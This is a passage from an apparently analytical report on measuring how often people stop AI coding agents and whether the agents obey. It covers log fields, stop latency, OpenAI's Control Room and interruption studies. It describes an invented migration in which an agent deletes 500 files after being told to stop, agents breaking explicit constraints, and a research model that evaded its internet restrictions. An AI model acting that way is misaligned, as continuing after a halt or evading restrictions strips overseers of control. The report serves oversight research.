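| Handback rate | Events after which the agent acts again ÷ all events | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |

Frequency comes closest to a halt rate per tool call, but an event requires the human to do something on the page, so stopping the agent and closing the browser isn't counted.

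Intensity measures how much of the work the person took over. Six one-step corrections and one six-step takeover have the same intensity but very different frequencies. In the caption to a table of dataset statistics, Guo and colleagues describe intensity as the percentage of all actions that humans took, which differs from the formula. For the standard tasks, the table gives 21.6%, but its average step counts work out at 23% by the formula and 18% by the caption. Anyone comparing another agent with the 21.6% figure would need the underlying counts.

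A halt's position in the run shows whether people step in early or late, which matters if agents obey less readily when they are close to finishing. Position works poorly for halts that end a run, because the halt determines the run's length. If someone stops an agent after three of an expected 50 steps, the run is three steps long and the halt falls at its end. For these halts, the share of the user's outcomes that the agent had already achieved is a better measure of progress.

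The handback rate separates corrections and pauses from takeovers, which is roughly the difference between redirecting an agent and dismissing it. It doesn't show whether the user allowed the agent to continue, because an agent that carried on against the user's wishes would raise the rate as much as one the user had asked to resume.

Guo and colleagues used the four measures to sort their users into groups. "Hands-off" users hardly ever intervened. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the job themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and traded control with the agent, while "collaborative" users made short, early interventions and then returned control. Twenty people are too few to show how common each style is elsewhere, but an average across all twenty would describe hardly any of them.

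### Repeated stops and stops that reach many agents

Each stop signal normally counts as one halt occasion, but signals about the same work count as a single occasion until the user lets the agent work again. For example, a user who types "stop" three times in a minute is making one request, so the three signals count as one occasion. This rule is better than a fixed window, such as five minutes, which would also merge two stops separated by a new instruction if both fell within the window.

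Suppose that agents obey the first message on nine halt occasions, and on a tenth the agent ignores two messages and obeys the third. The rate of ignored stops is then one in ten occasions (10%) but two in twelve messages (17%). The number of messages is still worth recording in a separate column, because a rise in messages per occasion may mean that agents are ignoring people or that stops are arriving late.

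Repeated stop messages can distort the denominator too. If a turn runs from one user message to the next, three stop messages split one turn into four, so a stop message should not open a new turn. Zhu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating the agent's next step after a message sent while it is working as a response to a tool rather than as one the user started.

When a stop reaches a parent agent and eight subagents, the numerator and denominator of the rate need to describe the same level, either the whole job or the individual agent. Nine agents working side by side for an hour produce nine agent-hours. One stop in that hour is one per hour of the job, or 0.11 per agent-hour. Counting its delivery to each of the nine agents gives one per agent-hour, which suits a study of whether each recipient obeyed. Dividing nine deliveries by one hour of the job would wrongly suggest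 that the user stopped the work about every seven minutes.

An operator who pauses 1,000 unrelated sessions at once has sent one signal. The firm should report this as one halt occasion affecting 1,000 sessions, and publish the session rate with and without it.

### Growth in use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. According to a later analysis by the company, the proportion of GitHub projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. If nobody changes how they work, twice as many users send twice as many halts and the rate stays flat. The count still matters to anyone who has to deal with the halts, since the expected number of continuations also doubles, but it doesn't measure whether people have become more inclined to stop their agents.

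User growth can also lower the rate without any change in behaviour. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and newcomers interrupt 5%, the overall rate falls from 9% to 7% as newcomers go from none of the turns to half.

Changes in recording can do the same, and faster. In the GitHub data of Richards and colleagues, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between 24 November and 8 December 2025 were code review requests, which are rare at other times. They suspect that GitHub only briefly recorded them as agent sessions. If users halted 5% of the other sessions and none of the reviews, the published rate for that fortnight would have dropped to 1.8%.

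### The minimum to publish

A published figure should give the rate both per turn that a person started and per hour of agent work. Each unit can mislead in a different way, so a difference between their trends suggests a change in how long agents run. For agents that work without user messages, the rate can be given per run instead of per turn.

A report should give the raw counts alongside the rates, so that readers can convert the rates or combine them with other data. These counts are halt occasions, conflicts, turns, working hours, sessions and users, and the number of sessions and users with at least one halt.

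Describing how halts are spread across users requires at least two figures, the share of users who sent none and the share of halts that came from the most active tenth. In the invented log at the start, 120 of the 200 users sent none. If the most active 20 sent 300 of the 500 halts and all belonged to one team, the count would fall by 60% when that team left, even if everyone else behaved as before.

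## What agent logs must record

A firm can publish these counts only if its software saved the necessary details when each halt happened. A log kept for billing or debugging will usually show which tools an agent called and what they cost, but it may not show when the instruction to stop reached the model. If that time wasn't recorded, nobody can recover it a month later.

### The event record

Each halt occasion needs its own record, with these fields:

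| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The session, the agent, and any parent agent or subagents |
| Issuer | The person, monitor or rule that sent the halt, and the reason if anyone gave one |
| Channel | Button, typed message, permission prompt, spending limit, process kill |
| Wording and scope | The exact text, and the work it covers |
| Time issued | When the issuer sent the halt |
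| Time delivered | When the software first passed the halt to the model |
| Task state | What the agent had finished when the issuer sent the halt, and what remained |
| Calls in flight | Every tool call then running, with its start and end |
| Calls begun afterwards | Every later call, with its start, its end and what it did |
| Last outside effect | The last change that the agent's work caused on any system |
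| Final state | The condition in which the agent left the work |
| Later resumption | Who lifted the halt, when, and in what words |

Logs must record the reason for a stop because it helps a coder judge whether the task was unfinished. T-Systems, a German IT company, documents an agent platform whose audit log records which administrator cancelled a run and why.

The party that halts an agent may not be the one that lets it resume. In a system OpenAI describes for long-running sessions, a monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. If the log recorded only "paused" and "resumed", a coder might conclude that the agent had overridden its monitor.

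The time of an agent's last outside effect usually has to come from another system's log. For example, an agent can hand 300 emails to a mail server in one call, and the server may keep sending them for minutes after the call ends.

The software should write "none" or "not recorded" instead of leaving a field blank. If the delivery time is blank, a coder can't tell whether the model never received the halt or the software failed to record when it did. The coder can rule out a conflict only in the first case.

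### A complete record

This is an invented record of the halt in the file migration. The agent moves the 40,000 files in batches of 500 and has finished 40 batches.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Session 88, agent 1, no parent, no subagents |
| Issuer | The server administrator. Reason: wrong access rights on the new server |
| Channel | Typed message, which the software delivers between tool calls |
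| Wording and scope | "Stop", covering the whole migration |
| Time issued | 14:07:10 |
| Time delivered | 14:07:51 |
| Task state | 20,000 files moved, 500 being copied, 19,500 untouched |
| Calls in flight | Call A, copy batch 41: 14:07:02 to 14:07:50 |
| Calls begun afterwards | Call B, delete the originals of batch 41: 14:07:55 to 14:07:58. Call C, list the files on both servers: 14:08:09 to 14:08:10 |
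| Last outside effect | 14:08:20, when the old server removed the last original in batch 41 (from the server's log) |
| Final state | 20,500 files only on the new server, 19,500 only on the old one. At 14:08:14 the agent reported that it had stopped |
| Later resumption | The administrator, at 15:30:00: "Access fixed, carry on from batch 42" |

The answer to all four coding questions is "yes", so the event is a conflict.

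Call A started before the administrator typed anything, so the 500 copies it made count as delay. Call B counts as a continuation because the agent had received "stop" four seconds earlier and deleting the originals was the next step of the job. Call C changed nothing and only let the agent report its progress, so it isn't new work on the task and doesn't count as a continuation. The work after 15:30 doesn't count either, because the administrator had lifted the halt.

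The administrator had stopped the migration because the new server exposed the files to the wrong people, and call B then removed the only other copies of 500 of them. Someone could still defend call B as tidying up a half-finished batch. If the coder records the continuation as one call affecting 500 files, readers who disagree with the coder can exclude it.

### Telling continuation from delay

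For each call, the coder compares its start time with the time the issuer sent the halt and the time the software delivered the halt to the model.

| Start of the call | Code |
|---|---|
| s < i | Delay: the call was already running |
| i ≤ s < d | Delay: the agent began the call without knowing about the halt |
| s ≥ d | Continuation, if the call advances the task |

Suppose the software had held the administrator's message until 14:08:00. Call B would have started at the same moment and deleted the same 500 files, but it would have counted as delay because the agent would not yet have received the message. If the log recorded when the message was issued but not when the agent received it, a coder could not distinguish this case from the one in the record.

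Start times can mislead when calls wait in a queue. An agent might queue a deletion behind a long background copy and be told to stop while the copy is running. The deletion then starts after the stop instruction, but the agent chose it before it knew about the halt. The deletion should therefore be coded as "delay", or as "left running" if the agent could have cancelled it.

A better test links each tool call to the request that led to it. Every call comes from one model response, and every response answers one request, which contains all the text the model had to work from. If that request included the halt, the agent chose the call after receiving the halt. This test doesn't use clocks, so it gives the right answer even when the chat server's and file server's clocks differ by several seconds. Each subagent needs the same check on its own requests.

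### Stop latency

In the invented record, the stop latency is 70 seconds, from 14:07:10 to 14:08:20. The first 41 seconds passed before the model received the message, and the other 29 came after. These two parts should be reported separately because they need different fixes. Software that delivered the message during call A could have cut most of the 41 seconds, but the deletion would still have happened unless the model obeyed.

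An average halt time hides the slow cases. Suppose a firm records 100 halts, of which 90 take 2 seconds, eight take 30 seconds and two take 2.5 hours. The average is 184 seconds, though no halt took close to three minutes. A median of 2 seconds, a 95th percentile of 30 seconds and a maximum of 2.5 hours are more useful to report.

Some halts have no known end, for example because the log closes while the agent is still working. Dropping these would remove the slowest cases. The firm should record each one as lasting at least as long as the log covers, such as "at least six hours", and include it when calculating percentiles.

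An agent can have low stop latency without obeying stops. If it ignores a stop and finishes its task, the recorded latency is the time the task had left. An agent that ignores every stop during ten-second jobs would have a lower median latency than an obedient agent that has to wait for large copies to complete.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a stop time for Control Room, a central system for ending AI jobs on its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an ID and sends it to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs output from a model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the job's requests once someone or something has told Control Room to end it.

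NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction to stop it. The delay comes from a cache, which stores permissions so that the engines can handle the volume of requests, so many stops may take effect sooner. If every permission lasted exactly 35 seconds and stops arrived at random moments, the average wait would be about 17.5 seconds. However, that design is only a guess, and the maximum alone doesn't show how the delays are distributed.

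The 35 seconds don't include any time before the instruction. In September a research model at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours after the alert, but the delay counted from the manual shutdown may have been only seconds. When a monitor's alert leads to a halt, the log should therefore also record the times of the alert and of the decision to stop.

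Detection takes time too. TechSpot reported in August that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and a person needed five more minutes to decide, the model could keep working for over 35 minutes after the suspicious act. Control Room's maximum delay would make up less than 2% of that time.

The timing also ends too early to measure stop latency as defined here. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script the model had already started could keep changing files.

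Control Room is a hard stop, so each use would count as a halt occasion but not as a conflict. OpenAI built it into the inference engine so that stopping a job wouldn't depend on the job's own code. It covers research jobs, since OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers. CIOL found no independent test results and no published figures on how often OpenAI has used Control Room to end a job.

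### What existing tools log

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending data to monitoring software. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for this export, lists more than two dozen kinds of event, but none covers pressing the interrupt key. The optional trace of each turn doesn't show interruptions either, because it ends with the same status whether or not the user cut the turn short.

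The closest match is a code for dismissing a permission prompt without answering it. In sessions run from a script or another program, the code also covers interrupting a turn while a permission request is pending. Claude Code recorded those interruptions as refusals before version 2.1.216, so a firm that counted uses of the code would have seen a jump after the update even if its users had changed nothing.

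When a user types "stop", Claude Code's export logs the prompt, but by default it records only the length, four characters, and not the text. Anthropic notes that the same event is also logged for turns that Claude Code starts by itself, so counting prompts doesn't give the number of human turns.

A firm can recover the delivery time with some effort. An optional setting saves every request to the model, including the whole conversation so far, and the first saved request that contains the "stop" shows when the software delivered it. Since version 2.1.274, each request and its response have shared an ID, so a coder can apply the test that doesn't rely on clocks. The copies in the event log are cut off at 60 KB by default, which could remove the newest message in a long session, so the firm would need the version of the setting that writes full requests to disk. That version also stores everything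 else in the conversation, which creates a privacy risk.

Claude Code logs a tool call's result and duration when the call finishes, so subtracting the duration from the log time gives the start time. A call that the user interrupts may never finish, and the only sign of it may then be a permission decision with no matching result.

GitHub's cloud agent, which works on software projects without a user watching, leaves different records. Richards and colleagues collected its session logs and the workflow runs, the GitHub jobs that executed the sessions. Each run has a status and a conclusion, which show how the job ended, but the researchers describe no field that identifies who stopped a run or when.

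Some sessions lack records that might show a halt. The dataset holds 635,886 sessions but 554,496 workflow runs, so if each run executed one session, about 13% of sessions have no run. The published average number of tool calls also implies that roughly 11,000 sessions have an empty log. Someone may have stopped some of these sessions within seconds, though there may be a more ordinary explanation.

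| Field | Claude Code export | GitHub's cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | User identity, but no event for an interrupt | Who started the run, not who stopped it |
| Channel | Only for stops at a permission prompt | No field |
| Time issued | Typed messages only | No separate field |
| Time delivered | Only from saved requests | No separate field |
| Task state | No | A general state for the task |
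| Calls in flight and afterwards | Calls that finished, with durations | Tool calls and results, step by step |
| Last outside effect | Partly: commits and pull requests | Pull request events, not linked to sessions |
| Final state | No | The run's conclusion and the pull request |
| Later resumption | Whether a session resumed, not who lifted a halt | Later sessions on the same task |

Claude Code takes some of its field names from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. These fields record the model's provider, the requested model, the response's ID, the tool call's ID and the reason the response ended. A response can end because the model has finished, requested a tool call or reached a length limit, among other reasons. Anthropic's examples of these reasons do not include a user's interruption.

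Tools for operators can also leave large gaps in the record. Microsoft's *Stop a session* documents a command that ends a hosted agent's session and returns an empty reply if it succeeds, which doesn't show the operator what the agent did last. On the T-Systems platform, an agent's workflow checks for a user's cancellation only at the end of its current step. Anything the agent does between the cancellation and that check is due to this delay, and a coder needs to know about the design to recognise it.

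### Coverage

Even complete logs describe only the agents that produce them. A data source's coverage is the share of all agent activity that it records. Claude Code, for example, exports no data until someone turns exporting on, and developers can switch off parts of the export unless an administrator has locked the settings.

Turning on the export for one product can also miss activity in related products. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, has its own export, which is available only on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork. Claude Tag, which people call up from Slack, doesn't receive the settings that an organisation manages from Anthropic's servers. Claude works under a shared identity in Claude Tag's channel sessions, so the user fields can't reliably show who called it up.

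A firm can't estimate coverage from its logs alone, because unlogged agents don't appear there. The firm's bill from its model provider gives an independent total of tokens, the units of text that models process. If the bill shows ten billion tokens and the logs account for seven billion, coverage is 70% by tokens, though agents that use other providers would be missing from both figures.

If the firm logged 500 halt occasions from 70% of its agents, and people halted the other agents equally often, the true total would be about 714. But the unlogged agents may be background jobs that nobody watches, which would put the total closer to 500, or experiments that their owners kill several times a day, which could put it above 714. The firm should publish the 500 alongside the 70% and offer the adjusted figure only as a rough guide.

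A model provider has wide coverage but can't reliably join separate API requests into sessions. As a result, it can't reliably measure session length and may count one halt many times. In a typical agent loop, each request repeats the conversation so far, so one typed "stop" reappears in every later request. An agent that stops at once might make one more request, to write its closing message, while an agent that ignores the halt might make 30. A random sample of requests would therefore contain the ignored halt 30 times as often, and the provider would overestimate both how often agents are told to stop and how often they continue anyway.

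A shared session ID would solve the problem. Claude Code can attach a trace ID to its requests when it connects directly to Anthropic's API, which lets Anthropic link those requests on its own servers. But tracing is off by default, and agents built by other companies may send nothing similar.

Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping AI models, raises the same question for research jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. At launch, the rule that blocks all requests if Control Room fails applied only to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

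### Stop drills

A firm can find out what its log misses by having someone outside the logging team stop agents, write down when and how they stopped each one, and compare these notes with the log. Homeland Security News Wire recommends holding stand-down drills with agents working as a team. Such drills test whether the log records when a stop sent to a parent agent reaches each subagent. OpenAI tested a monitor in a similar way, by replaying situations in which a model had previously misbehaved and checking which misconduct the monitor caught.

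The drill should use every channel that people use, and should send some stop requests at awkward moments, such as the middle of a long command. It should also send messages such as "stop using tabs" to check whether the log wrongly records them as halts. Each staged event needs a label so that it can be excluded from the real count.

A firm that stages halts to test its log should keep the results separate by channel. Suppose it stages 30 halts by button and 30 by typed message, and the log catches all 30 button halts and 24 of the typed ones. In a month of real use, the log shows 400 button halts and 50 typed ones. Dividing all 450 by the overall catch rate of 90% gives an estimate of 500 halts. Dividing only the 50 typed halts by their catch rate of 80%, then adding the 400 button halts, gives about 463. The second estimate is better because most real halts came by button, and the log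 catches those more reliably.

The correction is still rough because it rests on only 30 staged messages. The true catch rate for typed halts could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%, which would put the real number of typed halts between about 55 and 80. The result also holds only for the software version tested, so the firm should repeat the drill after any update that changes how the product handles or records interruptions.

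## What published session data show

No public dataset records halts in this detail. The nearest evidence comes from studies that report how often people interrupt coding agents, complain about their work or ask for changes.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's study of February 2026. They cover interactive sessions, in which a person works directly with Claude Code, and include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users who had completed around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

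Anthropic also had Claude analyze a sample of 500,000 interruptions to work out why users had interrupted, and published the most common reasons. The last column of the table below sorts these reasons by what the user probably wanted the agent to do next.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What the user wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | More work, done differently |
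| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Could be either |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No more work |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | No more work, at least for now |
| To change the requirements | 5% | More work, done differently |
| Reasons not listed | 32% | Unknown |

About 37% of the interruptions were redirections, and about 14% ended the agent's work. The remaining 49% could be either, so between 14% and 63% of interruptions ended the work. At interruption rates of 5% to 9%, users told Claude Code to drop its work altogether in 0.7% to 5.7% of turns. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing the rest of the list.

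The reasons are Claude's own classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking them against the transcripts by hand.

The interruption figures from Claude Code also don't apply to agents that run without a user present. In a sample of tool calls from Anthropic's API, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. At least a quarter of the sampled calls therefore came from agents with no visible person to interrupt them.

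### Why interruptions can rise with trust

Experienced users interrupt Claude more, but they also let it do more without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of Claude's actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. Once they turn approvals off, they can only step in by interrupting.

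Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns. A new user refuses the bad action in seven of those turns and interrupts in the other three. Later the same user turns approvals off, notices eight of the ten mistakes and interrupts each time. The interruption rate rises from 3% to 8%, although the user steps in less often than before. H also rises, because a refused permission doesn't normally count as a halt signal.

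This switch probably doesn't account for the whole increase. If users interrupted at one fixed rate in sessions with automatic approval and at another in the rest, the two rates would have to be 21% and 1% to produce the published figures:

- new users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%
- experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks and be better at spotting when to step in.

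The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, five months after the earliest of these accounts opened, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have interrupted it more from the start. Following the same users over time would separate the effect of experience from the effect of which users keep using the agent.

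Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because better work left people less to correct.

The approval figures date from February, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. The default is now auto mode, in which a classifier does most of the checking. The software developer Simon Willison calls this better than constant approval requests, because people tire of clicking "OK". But the share of sessions with automatic approval no longer shows how much users trust the agent, since many will have kept the default. If Anthropic's explanation is right, new users should now interrupt more than 5% of the time, because they have fewer chances to refuse.

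### Interruptions and complaints in SWE-chat

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, covers 589 people and 707 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Roughly 16% come from a single repository owned by Entire, the company whose logging tool produced the data.

In the Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written, and it stayed fairly stable from January to September. The overall rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, although the two groups were recruited very differently.

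Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, with corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. The combined 50.2% would overstate the stop rate, because most of the pushback consists of messages like "the tests are failing", sent after the agent has finished. In one group of prompts about user interfaces, the pushback rate was 74%, perhaps because people often have to see a screen before they can say what is wrong with it.

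Interruptions are also easier to identify than complaints. Claude Code's transcripts contain a standard line when a user interrupts a request, whereas a language model had to judge which messages were complaints. The monitoring export described earlier has no event for the interrupt key, so a firm counting interruptions may do better to search its saved transcripts.

### Whether agents or users stop the work more often

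The two studies differ on whether Claude Code or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that the difference grows as tasks become more complex. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. Differences in the users studied, the product version or the definition of a clarification could explain it.

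The two datasets cover different users and different tasks. SWE-chat's median turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data, and its most common specific request was to explain existing code. Anthropic found that Claude's questions increase faster than interruptions as tasks get harder, so a dataset of easier tasks would have fewer questions relative to interruptions. In SWE-chat, agents asked for clarification in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. A different mix of tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap.

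A difference in product version is a weaker explanation. Anthropic's data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and SWE-chat's from January to September 2026, but SWE-chat's clarification rate was stable throughout, including the weeks when the two studies overlapped. Any change that made Claude Code ask less would therefore have had to happen before SWE-chat's data begin.

The definitions probably matter most. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a clarification with AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a set of options. The dataset contains 8,601 calls to this tool and about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 calls per 100 prompts. This is close to the published rate, which suggests that the researchers counted uses of the tool. If so, their count would leave out questions that Claude asked in ordinary text at the end of its reply.

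Anthropic's category looks much broader. Claude's most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval (11%). If Claude stopped for any reason in this category in 8% of turns and users interrupted 6%, Claude would stop the work more often than users. But if only choices and vague requests counted as clarification, Claude's rate would fall to 3.8%, below the users' rate.

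The studies also seem to divide sessions into turns differently, but this can't explain the disagreement, because the effect is small and makes SWE-chat's rate higher. When Anthropic measures turn duration, a question from Claude ends the turn. In SWE-chat, a turn continues after AskUserQuestion until the agent gives its final response. If users sent 100 requests and Claude asked one question during each of ten of them, Anthropic's method would give 10 questions in 110 turns, or 9.1%, and SWE-chat's would give 10%.

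Researchers could settle most of this by using the public transcripts to label every question Claude asked in ordinary text, then recalculating the rate. The new rate would not directly change a count of halts, because an agent's own questions are not halt signals. But questions can reduce the number of halts, since a user who has just answered a good one has less reason to interrupt later.

### Broken instructions and conflicts

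Some agents ignore explicit instructions, and this looks closer to a conflict between finishing a task and stopping when told to than a complaint about failing tests does. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions for cases where an agent's work departed from what the developer asked for or meant. About 72% of the sessions came from chat histories that developers saved with the tool SpecStory. The rest came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the study isn't independent of Baumann and colleagues' work.

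A language model extracted 29,896 possible episodes of misalignment, and a second pass kept 16,118 of them. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes (49% in command-line tools and 32% in code editors).

The 38% is a share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong, not of all sessions. It corresponds to about 6,200 episodes, or 0.3 per session on average. Most of the constraints were not orders to stop working. Developers told agents, for example, to reuse an existing to-do list, keep a database change small or stop asking for confirmation.

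A few of the constraints were probably standing freezes, such as an order to leave a live system alone. If the agent's task required it to touch that system, the order conflicted with the task, and the agent carried on. The dataset may therefore include real cases of agents continuing despite an order to stop, but it can't provide a rate, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only when the developer complained or corrected the agent.

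Suppose agents run into a standing freeze 1,000 times. They obey it 900 times and break it 100 times, and developers notice and object to 60 of the violations. The study's method would find those 60 episodes. It would miss the 900 conflicts in which the agent obeyed, because developers had nothing to object to, and the 40 violations that nobody noticed. The true value of p is 10%, but the agent would have carried on in every conflict in the data.

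The same problem affects trends. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment became less frequent over time, while constraint violations made up a growing share of it. If agents' other mistakes become rarer, that share rises even when agents violate no more constraints than before.

### The search for cancelled runs

Usually no one is watching agents that work in the cloud, so we can learn little about them from interruption rates in interactive sessions. A count of runs that someone cancelled would be a better source. Nobody appears to have published one, although several datasets come close.

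AgentLogs, the collection of GitHub cloud-agent activity, has the broadest coverage. Richards and colleagues gathered 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public repositories, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. Developers didn't have to opt in, and the dataset includes sessions that ended in an error or never led to accepted code. Nearly all sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent, and each "session" is a single turn.

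GitHub records a separate conclusion for cancelled workflow runs, so anyone with the data could count them. Richards and colleagues report how sessions began, which tools the agents used and which models ran, but not how many runs someone cancelled.

A count of cancelled runs would need careful interpretation, because software can cancel runs too, and a developer may cancel one they started twice by mistake. Cancelled runs would also be hard stops, so they would help to estimate H for unattended agents but would not add any conflicts. Even so, the count would be the first public figure of its kind, and the data for it already exist.

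*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) looked at the same agent through 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It reports that 58% involved no human intervention. The study deliberately covers interventions that lead to more work, and counts only comments addressed to Copilot that start another session. The other 42% therefore doesn't show how often people stopped the agent.

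Sohail and colleagues' method could even hide a halt, because they attach each comment to the next session. If a developer wrote "@copilot stop" while the agent was working, the comment would appear in the data as the request that opened the following session. The researchers also dropped 49 pull requests in which at least one session contained no work, which they attribute to errors and timeouts. A run that a developer cancelled within seconds might look the same. Those 49 are less than 1% of the pull requests, so including them would hardly change the study's results, but they could matter in a count of very early stops.

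Microsoft has much more data. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses telemetry from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in two code editors during the first week of June 2026. The sample covers 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns and 3.2 million users, all in the United States. The telemetry includes the time, length and success or failure of model calls and tool calls, but no text from the user or the model.

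The study describes no separate status for work that a user cancelled. Its standard pattern for a turn ends with a final response from the model, so a turn that someone cut short during a tool call doesn't clearly fit. In a passage about why people switch models, Liu and colleagues give 8% as the normal rate of "non-success". That figure may include cancelled calls, but it would also include errors and rate limits. They also found tool failures in 9% of turns, but these were commands and edits that didn't work, so the figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 9% interruption rate.

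Adding one status code for cancelled turns to this telemetry would let Microsoft publish the number of cancellations without collecting any text. Even if users cancelled only one turn in 1,000, a week of data would contain about 95,000 cancellations, enough to compare short turns with long ones or weekdays with weekends.

TraceLab, the dataset by Zhu and colleagues, is far smaller, with 4,265 conversations from 43 developers. According to Richards and colleagues, it was released without prompts, tool inputs or agent output, so nobody could search it for a typed "stop".

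### The sessions that never reach a dataset

SWE-chat can miss sessions in which a user stops the agent for good. It collects session logs that developers have linked to a commit, which is a saved change to a project's code. If a user rejects everything the agent did and commits nothing, the log never reaches the dataset, and these are the sessions most likely to include a final stop.

Baumann and colleagues calculated how much their success ratings could be affected by abandoned sessions that they hadn't captured. The sessions they did capture averaged 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up a share *a* of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*).

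| Share of sessions abandoned | True average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows the value of *a*. Sohail and colleagues studied a sample of pull requests that wasn't limited to successful work, so it offers a loose comparison. Developers closed 31% of those pull requests without accepting the code. A closed pull request isn't the same as an abandoned session, but the figure suggests that a value of 20% or 30% for *a* would not be absurd.

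A stop rate needs a slightly different calculation because the missing sessions have their own stop rate, which is probably high. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 sessions, 200 of which never led to a commit.

| | Sessions with a commit | Sessions without one | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sessions with a stop | 160 | 150 | 310 |
| Share with a stop | 20% | 75% | 31% |
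| Stops that ended the task for good | 10 | 140 | 150 |

A dataset tied to commits would show a stop in 20% of sessions instead of 31%. It would contain only ten of the 150 sessions in which the user wanted the task abandoned, which are the stops that matter most here. A researcher using it might conclude that people nearly always interrupt to redirect the agent, when they ended the task in almost half of the sessions they stopped.

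Missing sessions could also explain why SWE-chat's interruption rate is lower than the rate for Anthropic's experienced users. If the missing sessions held 10% of all turns, and users interrupted half of those turns, the true rate would be 0.9 × 4.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 9%. The two groups of users differ in other ways, so missing sessions may not be the cause, but 4.5% is still more likely to be too low than too high for SWE-chat's own users.

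Some sessions that ended with a stop still appear in the data. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Such a session can be included if the developer commits code from other work and the session's log is saved with it.

Opting in creates a separate bias. Everyone in SWE-chat installed a logging tool and agreed to publish their sessions, and the SpecStory histories that Tang and colleagues used come from developers who chose to put them in public repositories. These people may be more interested in agents than most and watch them more closely. They may also behave better when they know strangers can read what they type. This bias could raise or lower the rate, whereas losing abandoned sessions almost certainly lowers it.

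AgentLogs avoids both problems for the agents it covers, but it only includes work on public repositories with at least ten stars (the number of GitHub users who have bookmarked the project). None of the public datasets include companies' private code. Anthropic's figures don't have this gap for Claude Code, because they don't depend on a commit or on a developer publishing anything.

### What agents did after a stop

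None of these studies reports what an agent did after someone told it to stop. They can help estimate H but provide no value for p.

Most recorded interruptions may have left nothing to measure, because Claude Code's interrupt key is a hard stop. A transcript can still show whether the agent resumed the halted work in its next turn. For example, the agent might run more installation commands after the user interrupted to ask again for a README update.

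| Source | Text of the session | Evidence of a stop | Can an outsider check what followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | Interruptions | No |
| Baumann and colleagues | Public | A line in the transcript | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Public | Only if the developer complained | Sometimes |
| Richards and colleagues | Public | Conclusion of the run | Only in a later session on the same task |
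| Sohail and colleagues | Public | None | Only by going back to the original logs |
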